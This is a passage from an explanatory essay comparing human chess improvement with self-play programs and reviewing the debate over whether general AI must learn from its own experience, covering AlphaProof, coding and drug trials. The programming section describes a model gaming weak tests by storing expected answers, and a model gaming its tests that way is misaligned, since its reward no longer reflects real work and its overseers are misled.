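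For chess, Güllich and colleagues followed all 77 children who ranked in the world's top ten for under-14s between 2001 and 2006, and looked up the earlier rankings of the 26 adults who had been in the top ten between 2015 and 2024. Nearly 90 per cent of the players were in only one of the two groups. Early promise can still matter when this figure is so high, because it is a share of everyone in either group. If 100 promising children and 100 later champions had 18 people in common, the two lists would contain 182 people, and 90 per cent of them would be on only one list. Yet almost one promising child in five would have become a champion, far more than among other children who play chess. They make the same point about sport, where young athletes who reach international junior championships are about 49 times as likely as others to reach senior ones.

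They also compared adults who had reached the world's top three with those who had ranked fourth to tenth. At their peak, the top three were 48 rating points stronger on average, but at age 14 they had been 62 points weaker. The reviewers note that comparing only elite players could weaken a link between early and later performance, but would not explain why it became negative. One group had only 15 players and the other nine, too few to rule out chance. The players also grew up at different times. Viswanathan Anand, the reviewers' example of a chess champion who was not a prodigy, turned 14 in 1983, when a young player in India had far fewer strong opponents than a child with an internet connection does now.

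These results don't contradict the survey in Buenos Aires, where players who started before twelve were much more likely to become international masters or grandmasters. An early start may help someone become a grandmaster without determining which grandmasters become world champions.

Güllich and colleagues found that the very best performers in sport and science had practised more activities outside their own field when young than those just below them. They had no such data for chess, so they cannot say whether young chess players would also benefit from practising other activities. In Scientific American's *Here's how much practice you need to become the best*, Edson Filho, a performance psychologist at Boston University, said the analysis also leaves out influences such as money and coaching.

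### What people gain from play alone, and what programs gain from self-play

Chess sites match players with opponents of about the same strength, so someone who only plays games online learns, like a self-play program, from games against near-equals. But AlphaZero went from random moves to a level beyond Stockfish's in four hours, while people can play for years and stay at the same rating.

Much of the difference comes from the number of games. Suppose one opening move wins 52 per cent of games and another wins 48 per cent, with no draws. To tell them apart from results alone, with the difference twice as large as its standard error, a player would need about 1,250 games with each, which would take more than eight months at ten games a day. A program that plays millions of games can learn this way, as TD-Gammon and AlphaGo's self-play policy did. A person can learn from a single game that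 a move loses a rook, provided the opponent takes it. An opponent of the same strength often doesn't, which may be why so many beginners on Chess.com keep pushing the g-pawn.

People therefore have a greater need than programs to be told which moves were good, because they can't make up for missing information by playing more games. A game with ten minutes per side can take twenty minutes, and it gives the player one result for perhaps forty decisions. In the same time, someone who solves a puzzle a minute gets twenty checked answers, and a game review evaluates all forty decisions. This could explain why practice on Chess.com was associated with 3.61 times as much improvement as playing games, though the players' own choices could also explain part of the ratio.

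AlphaZero gets its detailed feedback from its own search. People also think ahead and remember what they worked out, and the Lichess players who planned longer improved more. But a person examines far fewer positions, and overlooks the same things when planning as when playing. A player can review her games with an engine, which does the searching for her. She then learns from its evaluations, as Ruoss's network learned from Stockfish's, and unlike AlphaZero she gets feedback from a much stronger player than herself.

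Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a pupil, which allows a more direct comparison of playing and being taught because the learner is the same in both cases. After 50 passes through a small set of positions chosen to show one concept, the pupil handled new positions of the same kind at a level that AlphaZero's own training had taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play to reach. This comparison overstates the advantage of teaching, because self-play was improving all of the program's chess in that time. The teacher was the finished AlphaZero, which had learned the concept from its own games.

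## The argument from games to general AI, 2019 to 2026

AlphaZero could teach its earlier version only what it had already discovered. Nobody can teach an idea that nobody has had yet. Richard Sutton, who named temporal-difference learning, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, built a forecast about AI as a whole on this point. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A program that copies human records can't go far beyond what those records contain.
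2. In games, programs that learned from their own play became better than the best people.
3. Work outside games can also give a program results to learn from.
4. An AI that surpasses people in general must therefore learn mainly from its own experience.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument from games to general AI comes partly from a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that methods able to use ever more computing power had beaten methods built on people's understanding of the problem. The program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by searching deeply, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with a value function learned through self-play. Sutton thought that building in human knowledge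 helps a program at first but later holds it back, so researchers should build in only general methods of discovery.

Sutton's argument there allows for learning from human data. One of his examples is speech recognition, where programs that learned from huge collections of examples beat programs with hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Karvonen's model, which learned to represent the chessboard from human games alone, fits his argument at least as well as AlphaZero does.

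In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) grant that imitating people can make a program competent at many tasks, but argue that imitation alone probably can't make it superhuman at most important ones. They reason that AI companies have used up most of the good data or soon will, and that the data doesn't contain new theorems and technologies. They also write that progress from human data is "demonstrably slowing", but give no measurement.

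Their evidence for learning from practice is a list of games in which reinforcement learning matched or beat people, including backgammon, chess, Go, poker and StarCraft II. StarCraft II fits the argument badly, because AlphaStar relied on human games throughout its training.

Silver and Sutton admit that programs of this kind never moved from games to open-ended problems. They expect new ones to do so because AI agents can now run code, use a computer as a person does and operate instruments remotely, and so receive results from the outside world. They list dozens of measurements that could serve as rewards, such as costs, error rates, exam results and heart rates. Their argument depends most on the step from games to open-ended problems, which the evidence from games can't establish.

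### Do human records set a limit?

The chess evidence partly supports Silver and Sutton. Some models could beat the weak players they had copied, but nobody has shown that this works with top players, whose remaining errors are harder to average out. Ruoss's network, which copied Stockfish's judgements instead, remained weaker than Stockfish.

Silver and Sutton also argue from history that a program that only absorbs human thought would repeat the errors of its time. One trained on the opinions of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one trained on those of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each view by testing it against the world, which such a program does not do.

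Records can contain more than their authors understood, however. Johannes Kepler relied largely on observations by another astronomer, Tycho Brahe, to work out that Mars moves in an ellipse. Brahe's records contained the planet's positions as well as his opinions. Much of what language models read also records facts as well as opinions, including laboratory measurements and the results of games. The limit on copying is therefore strongest where a program learns to repeat people's judgements, and weaker where it reads evidence that nobody has fully analysed.

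### Learning the saxophone from notes

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a related worry in a June 2025 post, which Interconnects quotes. He described spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten at these jobs. His main complaint was that they did not improve with feedback as an employee would.

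Patel compared correcting a model in writing to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student tries to play, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the instructions and tries to play. Patel argued that no student would learn the instrument this way, however good the instructions became.

Tessler and colleagues had tried almost this arrangement with simple video games, and it worked. But those games depended largely on hidden rules, which a message can state. Colas and colleagues found that advice helped least in games that required quick reactions and precise control, and playing the saxophone is more like those games. So Patel's comparison holds for skills that people can't put into words, but it is too pessimistic for facts and rules. Editing a transcript to someone's taste probably involves both.

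In October 2025, after interviewing Sutton, Patel defended copying. He argued that imitation learning is continuous with reinforcement learning and that the two complement each other. A short calculation shows how close they are. Suppose a program gives probability p to the move in a game record. Imitation learning changes the weights in the direction that raises log p. Now suppose the program instead picks a move at random from its policy, and receives 1 if it matches the record and 0 if it doesn't. The two updates are:

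imitation = α × ∇ log p

reinforcement, on average = α × p × ∇ log p

Here α is the learning rate, and ∇ log p is the direction in which changing the weights raises log p fastest. Both updates point the same way, but the second is smaller. If the program gives the recorded move a probability of 1 per cent, learning by trial is a hundred times slower than copying. Hwang's models had this problem when none of their attempts solved a puzzle.

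Copying is therefore an efficient kind of reinforcement learning when somebody already knows the answer. Reinforcement learning differs from copying when the reward comes from winning instead of from matching a person, because a program can then be rewarded for a move that no one in the records played. This supports the usual order of training, copying first and then practising, as AlphaGo did. It also weakens Sutton and Silver's conclusion, because a general AI may need its own experience and still do better to start from human text.

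### Lambert's reply to Patel

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes Interconnects, thinks Patel is asking for the wrong thing. He argues that AI companies don't need to build something that learns like a person, and compares this to aircraft engineers giving up on building a bird. He expects language-model systems to keep learning, but not the way humans do.

Lambert thinks this is mostly a matter of giving models the right information. Nobody he knows has collected everything relevant to their job in a form that a model can read. By one estimate, his entire newsletter would be only 500,000 tokens. Some models could already read that much at once, but he had not tried it. He predicted better tools for managing such material in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027.

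GPT-6 Astra's results in ARC-AGI-3 give him some support, since it worked out unfamiliar games without any change to its weights. But those games are short, and Patel was asking for improvement over months. Lambert makes an exception for the hardest work, such as new biological research, which he writes that models must learn from scratch because no large body of text shows how to do it.

Lambert's systems would even count as reinforcement learning under Silver and Sutton's definition. That definition covers any method in which a program learns to reach a goal through trial and error, whether it changes its weights or only adapts to feedback it has just read. So much of the dispute is about where the learning has to be stored.

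### Can a copier learn to keep learning?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that lasting learning has to change a model's weights. He imagines a program that learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million steps, while a second model learns to predict its moves. The second model's training then stops, and it plays by predicting what the first would do next. It might imitate any stage of the first program's progress that it has seen, from beginner to expert. Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving over the next ten million moves, as the first program could.

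Byrnes's reason is that the first program improved by repeatedly changing its weights. The copier's weights are now fixed, so it would have to reproduce those changes in the temporary numbers it computes while reading. Byrnes grants that an ideal copier with unlimited computing power could do this by searching through all possible programs until it found the one that was doing the learning. A real network only finds the fixed calculation that comes closest.

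He thinks notes would not solve the problem, because a reader needs some understanding before notes are useful. He imagines a man from 30,000 BC who is given a database of a thousand textbooks and asked to design a cheaper laser sensor. The man could look up a safety limit for pulsed lasers, but he wouldn't know what a laser was and would have to study for years first. Ryle's poor chess player, by contrast, understood the maxims he could recite.

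Byrnes's readers raised several objections:

- One placed the limit in the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, instead of in imitation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only so many steps one after another in a single pass, and each step of learning depends on the last. A network that carried a large memory forward as it read could in principle copy a learning process. Byrnes agreed about the principle but thought that training would never find such a network in practice.
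- Another had built a small network of that kind. It learned to imitate a strategy for choosing among slot machines over 50 plays, and went on learning properly up to play 100. That strategy needs little more than a running count and average for each machine, so the result is a long way from copying a program that learns Breakout.
- A third pointed to published experiments in which a copier improved faster than the learner it had copied. Byrnes answered with a comparison. If you watch a friend take twenty tries to beat an opponent in a video game and then do it yourself in two, you have learned how to beat that opponent, not how to learn. He proposed cutting off the copier's training data well before the learner reached its best, to see whether the copier would continue upwards. The reader agreed that the graph he had relied on could not settle the matter.
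- Others suggested a loop in which a model works on a problem for months with notes, and developers then train its successor on the best results. Byrnes accepted that this would be real continual learning, because the weights change, but doubted that language models could keep it going without outside help.

The chess models support the simplest part of his claim. Karvonen's and Zhang's models did not get stronger from the games they played in tests. But Schultz's model learned from written search trees how to search new positions by itself. A model that learns by copying can therefore learn a procedure as well as a set of answers, at least when the procedure is a few moves deep. Nobody has shown this for a procedure that runs for millions of steps.

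Changing a network's weights through new training tends to overwrite what it already knows, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The version of AlphaStar trained by plain self-play had a mild form of this problem, and training against a mixture of old opponents largely fixed it. Developers of language models similarly mix old training material with new.

Opinions differ on how close continual learning is to being fully solved. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic expected it to be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, was more doubtful. He said that to learn as people do, a program would have to gather its own training data, work out for itself what problem it was solving, and learn new things without forgetting old ones. The computer scientist Yejin Choi was concerned that safety tests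 may no longer apply once a model keeps changing after its release.

### Four conditions that chess meets

Self-play works in chess because of four features, any of which other tasks may lack. The rules are exact, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. The rules also determine who won, so no one has to judge the result. Repeating a game takes very little computation. And the program always has an equally strong opponent in a copy of itself. The table compares chess with three other kinds of work.

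| | Chess | Formal proof | Programming | Drug trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules to simulate | Yes | Yes | For the code, but not for its users | No |
| A result no one must judge | Yes | Yes, if the statement is right | As far as the tests go | Partly |
| Cheap repetition | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
| Equal opponent | A copy of itself | None, but problems can replace it | None, but tests can replace it | None |

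### Formal proof

Formal proof is closest to chess. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a program checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to judge whether a finished proof is valid. When a learner proposes a step, Lean either rejects it or shows what remains to be proved, much as a chess program receives the new position after its move.

DeepMind's AlphaProof combined this with a search modelled on AlphaZero's. Silver and Sutton report that it started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more through practice. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest. With a second program for geometry, it matched a silver medallist's score. AlphaProof needed days of computing, whereas contestants have nine hours.

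AlphaProof did not have an opponent of similar strength to practise against, so it needed problems that were neither too hard nor too easy. DeepMind's 2025 paper in *Nature* describes two ways to supply them. The team translated many problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, which gave AlphaProof millions to practise on. When it faced an especially hard problem, AlphaProof generated millions of variations of the problem and learned from them.

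People still contributed a great deal, including the starting proofs, the original problems and Lean itself. Lean can't check whether a problem was translated faithfully, so a program may correctly prove a statement that differs from the one the mathematician meant. No checker can decide which theorems are worth proving, either. AlphaProof is good evidence that practice can take a program beyond copying people in fields other than games. But like AlphaGo, it learned from human examples first, so it doesn't show that a program could learn mathematics from scratch.

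AI systems went much further in 2026 and solved several long-standing open problems, but it is harder to establish how much reinforcement learning contributed. Companies are open about using it to train models that reason at length. Silver and Sutton cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which rewarded a model for correct answers and let it develop its own way of reaching them, though that model had already learned from a vast amount of text. But the laboratories have not disclosed enough about how they trained the models behind the 2026 proofs to separate what practice added from what the models learned from text. A proof that passes Lean doesn't settle the question either, because a laboratory can use Lean to check the finished proof without having used it in training.

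### Programming

A computer follows the rules of a programming language exactly, and a model can run the code it writes and see the result within seconds. Models that write code increasingly learn from running it, which Silver and Sutton count as a sign that learning from experience has begun.

The result is less reliable than a win at chess because it depends on the tests. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the test tries three lists. A program that stores the three correct answers and returns them passes, and reinforcement learning rewards it as much as one that actually sorts. Samuel had found a similar loophole in the training of his checkers program. Better tests close such loopholes one at a time, but they can't easily check whether the code is clear or does what its users wanted.

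In programming, tests can partly replace an opponent. One model could write tests meant to break another's code, and each would improve as the other did. This method would share a weakness of self-play, since a fault that neither model finds would survive, as KataGo's vulnerability to the ring attack survived its training.

### Work with slow or disputed results

Drug development lacks most of what chess offers. Nobody can simulate a human body exactly, and a trial takes years. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world trials are slow, and they offer this as a reassurance because it may slow down AI systems that improve themselves. But it also counts against their forecast, because a program can't learn from a hundred million drug trials.

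Learning from scratch can take an enormous amount of practice. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes a program trained from scratch to play Craftax, a game of exploration, crafting and fighting. The program needed 20 billion steps to reach 71 per cent of the maximum score, which would take more than 630 years in the real world at one step per second. Programs that start from human text may need far less practice, which is another reason to use the text.

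Silver and Sutton propose that an agent build a model of the world that predicts the effects of its actions, plan with it and correct it as results come in. A rough model can help, as one that imitated a human partner did in Overcooked. But an agent that plans with a wrong model can choose actions that work only in the model, so it still needs real results, which arrive slowly in medicine.

Outside games, people can also disagree about which result is better. Silver and Sutton describe a health assistant whose reward depends on a user's heart rate, sleep and steps. Suppose one plan lowers her resting heart rate but shortens her sleep by half an hour a night, while another does the opposite. Unlike in chess, no rule determines which plan won. Silver and Sutton would use the user's satisfaction to adjust how the reward combines the measurements, so that a little human feedback guides a lot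 of learning.

This seems to bring back the human judgement that they blame for limiting today's models, but they draw a useful distinction between predicting a result and reporting one. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it can only reward what she already believes about cakes. Someone who eats the cake can report whether it was good, so the program can discover recipes that the expert would have rejected. The distinction works well for cakes, which people can taste the same day, but the user of a health assistant may be pleased with a plan for years before finding out that it harmed her.

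### Silver's company and Sutton's objection to simulation

Silver is now trying to put the argument into practice. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised 1.1 billion dollars in April. One investor, the British government's Sovereign AI (2026), describes the company's aim as building systems that learn beyond human-generated data. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company uses "no pre-training, no human data". This approach is stricter than the one Silver and Sutton argued for in 2025, and stricter than that of AlphaProof, their main example outside games.

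In June, Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reported that Google Cloud would supply Ineffable Intelligence's computing. In September, Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported that investors had valued the company at 5 billion dollars and that three of its six new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. The company has not announced a research result, so it has not yet shown how far learning without human data can go outside games.

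Sutton has started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complicated than any program or simulator, so a program's picture of it will always be approximate and the program must keep correcting it. AlphaZero never faced this problem, because its simulator contained every rule of chess. If Sutton and Javed are right, a program that practised until it was superhuman in a simulated world would still have to keep learning in the real one.
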